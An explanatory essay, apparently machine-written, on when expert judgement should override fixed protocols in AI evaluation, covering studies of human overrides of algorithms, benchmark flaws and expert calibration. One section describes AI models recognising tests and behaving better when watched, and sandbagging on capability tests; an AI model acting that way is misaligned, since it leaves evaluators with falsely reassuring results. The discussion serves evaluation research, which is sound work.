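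The team first interviewed senior experts about specific AI answers, asking what had led to each judgement and what would have changed it. A smaller group turned the interviews into written standards and revised them until other experts could apply them consistently. Experts then labelled a set of examples, and the team adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced those labels. The team kept the standards fixed during this step so that nobody could redefine a good answer to suit the judge.

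Two experts who had not helped write the standards then labelled new examples. Their alpha was 0.83 for the type of source an answer cited, 0.72 for whether the answer was politically neutral, and 0.69 for whether a state controlled the source. The last figure was down from 0.93 on an earlier set, but it was less certain because state-controlled sources were rare in the new examples. Kappa has the same problem when unsafe outputs are rare.

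The automated judge matched the experts' final labels for single citations well. Its F1 scores, which combine how many of its labels were right with how many of the experts' labels it found, were 0.81 for source type, 0.97 for state control and 0.86 for neutrality, where 1 is perfect. It did worse at rating the sourcing of whole answers, where the correlation between its scores and the experts' was only 0.37. People comparing AI models probably care more about whole answers than about single citations.

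Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI agents design their own judges without the experts' standards. The expert-guided judge had a kappa of 0.79 with the experts at spotting bad sources, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the other two. This comparison favours the expert-guided judge, because nobody had told the two agents which kinds of source the experts considered bad. But it shows that a capable model won't necessarily infer what experts want.

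The method achieves high agreement partly by revising whatever experts disagree about. When a disagreement reflects what Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism", they ask a larger group and, if necessary, take a majority vote. A question that split experts six to four then has one correct answer, which the automated judge will give every time. They acknowledge that this hides real ambiguity and that another equally qualified panel might have set different targets. They plan to flag contested cases in future, which would be more useful to a developer than a confident verdict.

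### Two chemists and a third who gave 0

When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with its help and rated how much it helped from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which matches the rubric's description of a 3. A third considered it a very weak assistant and gave it 0, the score for a model that offers nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. The biology experts' median was 2.

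Unlike the psychiatrists' argument about disclaimers, this one is mainly about a fact, namely whether the model can give a chemist expert-level help with a particular weapon. But the experts may have been rating different things, because each scored a scenario they had developed with the model. One chemist may have chosen a harder problem or asked worse questions. The other two may have supplied much of the skill themselves and credited the model with it.

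If the two favourable scores were both 3, the three scores average 2, which on this rubric means the model saves an expert meaningful time, though none of the chemists reported that. Averaging also lets the 0 offset part of the other two scores, but the 0 shows only that one chemist tried and got nothing useful. If even one of the others really did get expert-level help, the model can provide it.

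The disagreement made little difference to Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic already treated the model as able to help people make known weapons, and it noted that no expert had given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. If one chemist had given a 4 and another a 0, Anthropic would have needed to know why. It could find out by asking each chemist to score the others' transcripts without knowing whose they were. If the third chemist still gave 0 to sessions that the other two rated 3, they would be disagreeing about how to judge the same help. If he also gave those sessions a 3, the original scores would have differed because the chemists got different help from the model.

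## Whether experts improve results when they override a protocol

Most studies comparing experts with formulas measure accuracy across all cases, including the many on which the two agree. But when an AI system scores 62 on a protocol's test and a specialist gives it 78, the developer needs to know how often people are right when they override a protocol. Researchers have studied this in courts, probation offices, child protection and companies, where people override formulas thousands of times a year.

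### How many wrong overrides are too many

Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. An expert reviews them all and corrects 60 of the 100 errors. She also overrides 10 per cent of the 900 right answers, which creates 90 new errors, so the number of errors rises from 100 to 130. It would stay at 100 if she overrode only 60 of the right answers, or 6.7 per cent.

This expert has some ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, since she is six times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. She still makes the results worse because right answers are nine times as common as wrong ones, so only 60 of her 150 overrides (40 per cent) are correct. If all errors are equally bad, overrides improve the results only when more than half of the overrides are correct.

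If the rule were less accurate, she could wrongly override a larger share of its right answers without doing net harm. If it were wrong in 300 cases and she still corrected 60 per cent of the errors, she could override up to 180 of the 700 right answers, or 25.7 per cent. If it were wrong in only 20 cases, her limit would be 1.2 per cent of the right answers.

The limit moves much further when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose the 1,000 cases are AI models that a test has cleared, that 100 of them are dangerous, and that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the specialist catches 60 of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 90 harmless ones, she makes more errors than she corrects but halves the harm. Suppose instead that the test flagged all 1,000 models and 100 of them are harmless. If she clears 60 of the harmless models and 90 of the dangerous ones, she multiplies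 the harm by 8.5.

| Results she overrides | A miss is as bad as | Harm before, in false alarms | Harm after | Break-even rate of wrongful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | 1 false alarm | 100 | 130 | 6.7% |
| "Safe" | 9 false alarms | 900 | 450 | 60% |
| "Dangerous" | 9 false alarms | 100 | 850 | 0.7% |

If a missed problem is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, it is worth letting experts raise alarms if more than one in ten of those alarms is correct, but worth letting them cancel alarms only if more than nine in ten cancellations are correct. This is the main argument for the one-way rules described earlier.

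### Scoring both answers

Sales forecasting provides the cleanest evidence on how often people's overrides are right. A company can record the software's forecast, the planners' revised forecast and what it sold, so researchers can score both forecasts in every case.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected 66,068 of these records from three manufacturers and a retailer for *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006). At each company, staff met to review the software's forecasts and changed some of them, often to account for information the software lacked, such as a coming promotion. At the manufacturers, downward revisions cut the average error from 46.9 to 26.6 per cent of actual sales, but upward revisions raised it from 29.1 to 39.6 per cent. The median error after upward revisions fell slightly, from 20.2 to 17.6 per cent, so a minority of very bad revisions must have caused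 much of the increase in the average.

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that the manufacturers' revisions reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points overall. About a third of the upward revisions were in the wrong direction, because sales turned out lower than the software had forecast. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism for the poor upward revisions, since planners and their marketing colleagues wanted promotions to succeed.

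The retailer's planners looked much worse, because their upward revisions doubled the average error from 32 to 65 per cent. But Fildes and Goodwin found that what these planners called a forecast was often an estimate of how much stock the shops would need to avoid running out, not of the most likely sales. The same confusion could affect a specialist who rates a model at 78. She may think the true level is 78, or she may think it is lower but that the developer would be wise to act as if it were 78. In the second case, a developer that added its own margin for error would count her caution twice.

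### Overrides that change the outcome

Agencies that supervise offenders score each person's risk of reoffending and usually let officers override the result. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Lowenkamp, Cohen and colleagues (2020) examined the records of 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. Nearly all the overrides raised the risk level, and they moved many people, especially those convicted of sex offences, into the highest categories. The adjusted levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

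Other agencies had similar results. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) studied 40,539 people in Ontario in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*. Staff had overridden the score in 15.4 per cent of cases, and 94.1 per cent of those overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, studied a statewide sample of young offenders in Ohio and found that both the original and adjusted levels predicted reoffending, but the original levels did so better.

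These studies have an advantage over many others because most of the people in them live in the community, where researchers can see who reoffends at every risk level. But worse predictions do not necessarily mean worse decisions. An officer may raise the risk level of someone convicted of a sex offence because another offence would be unusually harmful, even if it is not unusually likely. Closer supervision may also prevent the offence the officer feared, in which case a correct override appears in the data as a mistake.

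Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, tried to measure the effect of the override itself among people released on parole in Georgia from 2013 to 2015. An algorithm gave each person a score from 1 to 10, with stricter levels of supervision starting at scores of 6 and 9. They focused on 8,352 cases near these cutoffs and relied on the random assignment of parole officers, which gave strict and lenient officers similar parolees. Fewer parolees were rearrested within three years when officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended, but rearrests did not change significantly when officers chose more lenient supervision.

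This result favours the officers, but it doesn't show that they identified the right people. Stricter supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone near a cutoff, in which case the agency could get the same benefit by lowering the cutoff.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come to court or committed another crime. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. They can check the result when a judge releases someone the algorithm recommended detaining, but not when a judge detains someone it recommended releasing. They also can't assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have noticed something that made them riskier.

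Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain. A strict judge will have fewer releases go wrong because she releases fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For this they needed to know how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. Without further assumptions, they could say only that between 0 and 98 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

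They solved this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges almost at random among people arrested at the same time and place, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone whose score was below a certain level, so their cases showed how nearly all of those defendants behaved. The researchers plotted the judges' release rates against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this at a range of scores to work out how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

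By this estimate, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides raised the rate of misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 69 per cent of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing defendants at random, though that figure is much less certain. Releasing everybody would apparently have led to a lower rate of misconduct (14.7 per cent) than the judges had among the people they chose to release (15.9 per cent). These figures depend on extending the trend correctly, but an analysis that relied less on this still found that at least 87 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

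Employers rarely learn how the applicants they rejected would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for a low-skilled job similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore it. These firms constantly struggled to keep staff, and half of the workers whose jobs had ended had stayed 99 days or less. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25 per cent longer.

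Among 445 managers who made about 91,000 hires, some more often made exceptions by choosing a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one (a yellow over a green, or a red over either). Workers stayed about 6 per cent less time if their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. That alone doesn't prove that the exceptions were mistakes, because some managers may have had unusually weak green applicants or lost the good ones to other employers.

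Hoffman and colleagues looked for applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later. If managers had good reasons for their exceptions, the people they chose first should have stayed longer. But compared with the applicants rated red who were hired before them, passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer and passed-over yellows about 12 per cent longer. The difference between passed-over greens and the yellows hired before them was only 4 per cent and could have been due to chance. This check leaves out everyone the firms never hired, but it comes close to comparing the results of the manager's choice with those of the test's choice. Where the researchers had data on output per hour, they found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

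### What the better overriders knew

The remaining 10 per cent of judges in the bail study did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify these judges reliably, so Angelova and colleagues compared a group who were more likely to have beaten the algorithm with the rest. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. They seemed to differ mainly in how they used information that the algorithm ignored.

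The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff that did predict it, such as a threat to a victim. After they handled the case of someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while on bail, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

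So extra information was not enough to improve results, because both groups had it. Credentials would not have helped the court pick the better judges either. Years of experience, a law degree and time as a prosecutor did not predict who was in the better group, and former police officers were less likely to be in it.

Experts have a clearer advantage when a protocol malfunctions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. The software flags the highest-risk cases as "mandatory", and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. After introducing the tool, the county discovered that a software fault was feeding some wrong data into the calculation, often by recording a zero where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*,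 recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with those the workers had seen.

The workers often disregarded the wrong scores. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher but only about 30 per cent of the others. They were less successful at disregarding false alarms, investigating 57 per cent of the calls where a mandatory flag was wrong, compared with 66 per cent of all calls with a mandatory flag.

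De-Arteaga and colleagues also had selective labels, because they could see outcomes only for calls the county investigated. Among the investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This suggests that the hotline workers had chosen well, although an offer of services reflects another official's judgement and doesn't prove that a child was in danger. The recalculated score is also only what the algorithm would have produced if it had worked properly. The workers were correcting a faulty algorithm, which is probably easier than improving on a working one.

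The staff had several advantages. They had heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves, and had learned to assess cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who start after a tool arrives will be as good at noticing its mistakes. An AI developer might have the same worry about evaluators who have only ever read the final scores.

The size of an override can also indicate how good the reasons for it were. When the manufacturers' planners made a relatively large upward revision, they had the direction right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for smaller ones. For downward revisions the figures were 79 and 63 per cent. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because large changes take nerve, so people make them only when they have reliable information, while many small changes are just tinkering. However, the planners' large upward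 revisions were often in the right direction but much too big.

Fildes and Goodwin advise companies to record an explicit reason for every override. This would discourage tinkering and let a company learn later which kinds of reason were good. The advice is sensible but untested at the four companies, because none of them kept useful records of this kind. The Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject mandatory flags and still rejected about a third of them, so requiring permission may not deter people much.

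### How much of this applies to AI models

The hotline study is probably the closest to AI evaluation. The hotline workers could check a family's records, although the software didn't show them which data had gone into its score. Similarly, a specialist can read the transcripts behind a score of 62 and see whether the model refused the questions or lost access to a tool. As with Meehl's broken leg, the specialist's override deserves most trust when other people can check the fact behind it.

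The bail and hiring results are only limited evidence against overrides by AI specialists. The judges and managers were compared with formulas fitted to thousands of real outcomes. Nobody has fitted a test of weapons risk to real attacks, so such a test could be wrong far more often, which would make it easier for imperfect experts to improve on it. The judges and managers also worked under poor conditions. The judges generally decided before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and the managers rarely supervised the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' private information may be more valuable for skilled and complex work. A virologist who has questioned a model for weeks should know more about it than a judge knows about a defendant, but she has had even less chance to learn from her mistakes.

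A more serious obstacle is that each expert overrides too few tests to judge her record. The bail judges averaged about 610 cases each, and that was still not enough to say reliably which of them were good. A specialist might override a test on five models in her career. Even if the developer learned whether she was right each time, someone tossing a coin would have a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four of the five right. Distinguishing an expert who is right 60 per cent of the time from one who is guessing would take roughly 150 overrides with known outcomes. A developer could get some evidence of specialists' skill by asking them to predict smaller things, such as which failed tasks a model will complete after engineers fix the prompts. It would then know who is good at spotting a flawed test, but not who is good at judging the risk of an attack.

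Public pressure may also affect how often people override an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon after the vote. The rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the judges' decisions were not noticeably better.

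A recommendation can have a similar effect without an election. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive one. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for their decisions, perhaps because a judge who followed the advice is easier to defend if something goes wrong. A test score below the threshold could protect an AI evaluator from blame in the same way. If she privately doubts a score of 62 but lets it stand because nobody could blame her for following the policy, researchers have no override to study.

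## Whether AI tests measure what they are used to decide

An evaluator who chooses not to override a score of 62 trusts that the test measures what the developer needs to know. That trust was justified for the formulas that beat clinicians and parole boards, because they had predicted outcomes that researchers could check. No AI test has a comparable record on catastrophic misuse. But researchers can check some tests against results available sooner, such as whether a software project would accept the code a model wrote, and they have found large errors with several causes.

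### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied for the highest score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports how these two and four other models did on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, and no model met the standard on any task.

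A single score can hide a gap like this because it averages different abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two slightly older models: GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the whole index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Benchmarks also tend to leave out work that software can't easily grade, such as designing a clear chart or planning a research project, both of which Epoch includes in its hand-graded tasks.

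The index and the hand-grading had agreed better a month earlier, when *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65 per cent. That round had only 11 tasks, and each model attempted each task once, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, ranked the November models the other way. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), although the two models ran at different settings and Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. So the index didn't reflect a large difference at one employer, but Fable 5.2 isn't necessarily the better worker elsewhere.

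The hand-graded percentages are easy to misread too. A score of 65 per cent means the work met 65 per cent of the requirements in Epoch's rubric, but Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Such a report can earn most of the rubric's points even though its main conclusion is worthless. But Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the average leaves out some of what the models do well.

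Software offers a more controlled comparison. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bugs from 12 popular Python projects, and automated tests grade a model's fixes. Epoch AI points out that these are mostly simple bugs. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether the fixes that pass would satisfy the people who maintain the projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

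The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had accepted years before, and this time they accepted only 68 per cent. METR treated the shortfall as noise and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its fixes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50. Even after this correction, the models' scores were about 24 points lower than their benchmark scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some were merely untidy, while others broke another part of the program or didn't solve the problem.

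METR's correction accounts for good fixes that maintainers reject, but not for bad ones they accept. If maintainers accepted a tenth of the bad fixes, a raw acceptance rate of 34 per cent would mean that (34 − 10)/(68 − 10), or 41 per cent, of the fixes were good. Other features of the study put the models at a disadvantage. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study is better evidence of what passing this benchmark means than of how well current models write code.

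When the automated tests erred, they almost always overstated ability. The maintainers reviewed fixes for 27 bugs after those fixes had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one bug. A test of dangerous capabilities that erred this way would cause false alarms but miss few real dangers. Tests can also understate ability, as when a model refuses some questions, so a developer has to find out which way its own test errs.

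### Scores that depend on the setup

To test a model on a long task, evaluators connect it to a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model instructions and tools. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching the scaffold changes results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model.

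The effect can be much larger. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve the tasks in them. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a powerful harness and 63 per cent with the benchmark's standard one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Its successor scored 100 and 70.3 per cent, in results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

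Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and the best available product to find out what the strongest models can do. Tests for a capability threshold should use the best product, because someone planning an attack won't limit himself to the standard tools. Suppose the score of 62 came from a standard scaffold and the specialist had used the model with better tools. Her 78 and the test's 62 could then both be right, because they would measure different combinations of model and software. Averaging them would make no sense, and the developer should rerun the test with her tools.

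A test score can also depend on the computer the test runs on. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, from a strict limit to no limit. The model succeeded 6 percentage points more often with no limit than with the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes and hardly affected the score, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the model could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages, and it solved tasks it had previously failed.

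Tight resource limits favour a model that writes efficient programs, and loose ones favour a model that uses brute force. Evaluators could reasonably test for either, but they can't compare scores across the two setups. The top models on public rankings are often only a few points apart, and Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points until evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

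Some setup errors are unintentional. Many evaluators reach open-weight models through outside companies that host them. Epoch AI found that some of these hosts returned errors or cut answers short, which a grading program normally marks as wrong. At one host, the setting for how hard a model should reason never reached the model, so it performed the same at all three levels.

Other variations do not matter much. Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with one open-weight model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, and the model's average score ranged from 74 to 80 per cent. If the model's true success rate were 77 per cent, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 3 points on 198 questions, so the changes in prompts and settings may have had no effect.

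*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a setup that matters more for safety. Some evaluators tested Fable 5 through one of Anthropic's own apps, where its filters passed prompts on sensitive topics, such as biology and cybersecurity, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The app recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Testers could use these results as they were to judge what the public could get from Fable 5, but not to judge what it could do if someone got past the filters, because some of the answers, mostly on the dangerous topics, came from Opus 4.8.

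### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control.

Suppose a model's test score is the sum of its general ability and some skills that are useful only on that test, and that the two are independent. Across models, ability has a variance of 100 and the test-only skills have a variance of 25. Ability then accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in scores, and a model that scores 10 points above average is, on average, 8 points more able. Some developers then train their models on similar questions, which raises the variance of the test-only skills to 100. A model that scores 10 points above average is now, on average, only 5 points more able, although nobody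 has changed the test or broken any rules.

Hong and colleagues compare models trained in this way to high-school students whose teachers prepare them for a particular exam. The effect on safety depends on which score the developer wants. A developer wants a high score on a coding benchmark, but has little reason to help its model do well on a test of dangerous biology, where a high score could mean expensive safeguards. A model trained to refuse the exact kinds of request that appear in a safety test will look safer than it is.

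Outsiders rarely know what was in a model's training data, so they can't easily measure how much familiarity raised its score. They can, however, test the model on new material. Mantell and Stewart describe how Epoch AI did this with Slay the Spire, a strategy game that is nearly a decade old and that models know a lot about. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17 per cent of its runs in the original and 35 per cent in the sequel, released in 2026. The sequel is easier at that difficulty, since top human players win about 95 per cent of runs there and 85 per cent in the original. But a model relying mainly on its knowledge of the original should have struggled with the sequel.

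Another remedy is to keep questions secret. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20 to 45 per cent within about a week in 2026 to stop models from relying on memorised answers. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to the test, but outside experts are then less able to spot a bad question.

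### When a test becomes too easy

*A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that works only within a certain range. If a model is too weak for nearly all the questions or strong enough for nearly all of them, a change in the model's ability hardly changes its score.

Suppose a model improves by enough to raise its success rate on a typical question from 50 to 73 per cent. In a common statistical model of test scores, this multiplies its odds of success by about 2.7, whatever the odds were to begin with. On a test of 100 equally difficult questions, the same improvement looks very different depending on where the model started:

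| Score before | Score after | Expected gain | Standard deviation of the gain, from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73 | 23 points | 6.7 points |
| 90 | 96 | 6 points | 3.6 points |
| 98 | 99.3 | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |

In the last row, evaluators might well see no gain, even though the model had improved as much as in the first row. To show the gain as clearly as in the first row, the test would need about 2,000 questions of the same difficulty instead of 100.

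Models now score at or near the maximum on many tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A perfect score shows that a model can do everything on the test, but not how much more it can do. A low score on a hard test of a dangerous capability is reassuring, but the test can't provide that reassurance once every new model gets full marks, so developers have had to turn to other evidence.

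Replacing the easy tests creates a different problem, because it can change how models rank. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis scored it at 61 and Fable 5.1 at 66. TRT Haber reports that four days later the company added new tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, which was saturated, and the scores fell to 55 and 57. Three days after that it added two more tests, and the models tied on 53. These changes may well have improved the index, but choosing the tests was a matter of expert judgement, and those choices removed Fable 5.1's 5-point lead within a week.

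### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI and Anthropic report in system cards that models sometimes show signs of recognising that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10 per cent of real tasks, but in only 1 per cent of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 60 per cent of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 4.6 per cent. If the next version recognises 95 per cent of them, they will measure about 1.5 per cent and may conclude that the model has become much safer, even though it behaves the same in real use. Running more tests would make them more confident in this figure without correcting it.

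A model might also do worse on a capability test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, warns of this with GPT-6.2 Astra and thinks the model is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will reward, though this is one user's impression and not a measurement. Signs that a model recognises a test don't prove that it changed its behaviour. Evaluators have to compare its behaviour in tests it recognises and tests it doesn't, which is difficult because it may recognise a test without showing it. Experts have the same difficulty, since a virologist's questions about a dangerous pathogen may look just as much like a test.

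### Checking automated graders against people

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, compare a model's work with a paid professional's and count the projects on which the model did at least as well. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent. When AI judges did the grading instead, Opus 4.8's score was about two and a half times too high and GPT-5.5's almost three times too high.

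The AI judges still ranked the models correctly, so they would be good enough for someone who only wanted to know which model was better. They would be no use for deciding whether a model had reached a threshold. If a policy required action at 10 per cent, both models would have exceeded that level according to the AI judges, at roughly 21 and 19 per cent, but neither would have according to the human evaluators.

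The judges' main weakness was that they couldn't use professional software well enough to inspect the work. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model remained flawed. An evaluator had to open the model to notice the flaws.

Experts can correct this kind of error by grading a random sample of the answers. Suppose an automated grader passes 600 of 1,000 answers. Experts check a random 100 of the passes and accept 50, then check a random 50 of the failures and accept 2. The developer can estimate the true success rate as 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.04, or about 32 per cent, give or take about 6 points. This method assumes that the experts are right.

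### Better protocols or more judgement?

Defenders of protocols can reply that each of these faults calls for a better protocol. Evaluators can specify the scaffold and the computer, keep some questions secret and replace tests that have become too easy. Anthropic recommends setting two resource limits for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the task is stopped. The two should be close enough that any difference between their scores could be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, setting the higher limit at three times the recommended resources cut crashes and similar errors from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent without significantly changing the score.

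AI may also make tests easier to repair. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that coding tests can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one specific change rather than every valid solution. It adds that such flaws have recently become easier to detect. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two of the group's benchmark developers discuss why saturation is less alarming than it seems and how AI can speed up work on new tests.

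Human graders have faults too. METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the fixes that their own projects had once accepted, although they thought the average one was 90 per cent of the way to being acceptable. This may be partly because they were reviewing old bugs without their usual automated checks, and because a project's standards can change. Style also affected their decisions about the AI-written fixes, which may be reasonable because maintainers have to work with untidy code for years. But a grader who marks down a working plan for a weapon because it is badly written would be making a serious mistake.

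The studies that exposed the benchmarks' flaws also largely followed protocols. METR hid the authors' identities, gave its reviewers a fixed set of questions and measured how often they rejected good work. Epoch AI graded against a rubric. Neither simply asked an expert for an overall impression of a model. Their results support replacing automated grading with structured human grading where the two disagree, but not letting a specialist's score of 78 override a test.

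This reply is persuasive about the next version of a test, but a developer may have to decide with the current one. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. A developer could write into its policy that the score prevails only if the evaluators have matched the setup, checked a sample of the grading by hand and confirmed that the questions are still hard enough. It would then have settled when to set a score aside before anyone knew whom that would suit. Checking by hand works for code because maintainers can recognise a good fix, but nobody can check a plan for a biological weapon by carrying it out.

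## How to judge when no outcome can be checked

The reputation of formulas comes from studies where researchers later learned the outcome, such as whether a parolee reoffended. Nobody can observe an unprecedented catastrophe in time to prevent it, and no agreed observation would settle whether an AI system is conscious. Evaluators can still test experts on related questions with known answers. Where no such questions exist, evaluators can at least write down their assumptions and work out what follows.

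### Testing the experts first

In 1987, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, began publishing a method for testing experts. Researchers have since used it to study nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and volcanic hazards during the eruption on Montserrat.

An analyst asks each expert the real question, along with calibration questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For every question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that she thinks the answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance, respectively, of being below them. Her range from low to high should therefore contain the truth nine times out of ten.

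Each expert then gets two scores. Calibration is roughly the probability that someone with perfectly judged ranges would do at least as badly as the expert by chance. Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower, and it is included because an expert can be well calibrated with ranges too wide to be useful. The analyst multiplies the scores to get the expert's weight on the real question, and can set the weight to zero for anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff.

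Suppose three virologists answer ten calibration questions, each about the percentage of novices who completed some laboratory task in a past trial. The cutoff for calibration is 0.05.

| Expert | Width of range | Answers inside it | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60 points | 10 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 19% |
| Omar | 30 points | 9 of 10 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 81% |
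| Lena | 10 points | 5 of 10 | 0.01 | 1.76 | 0.02 | 0 |

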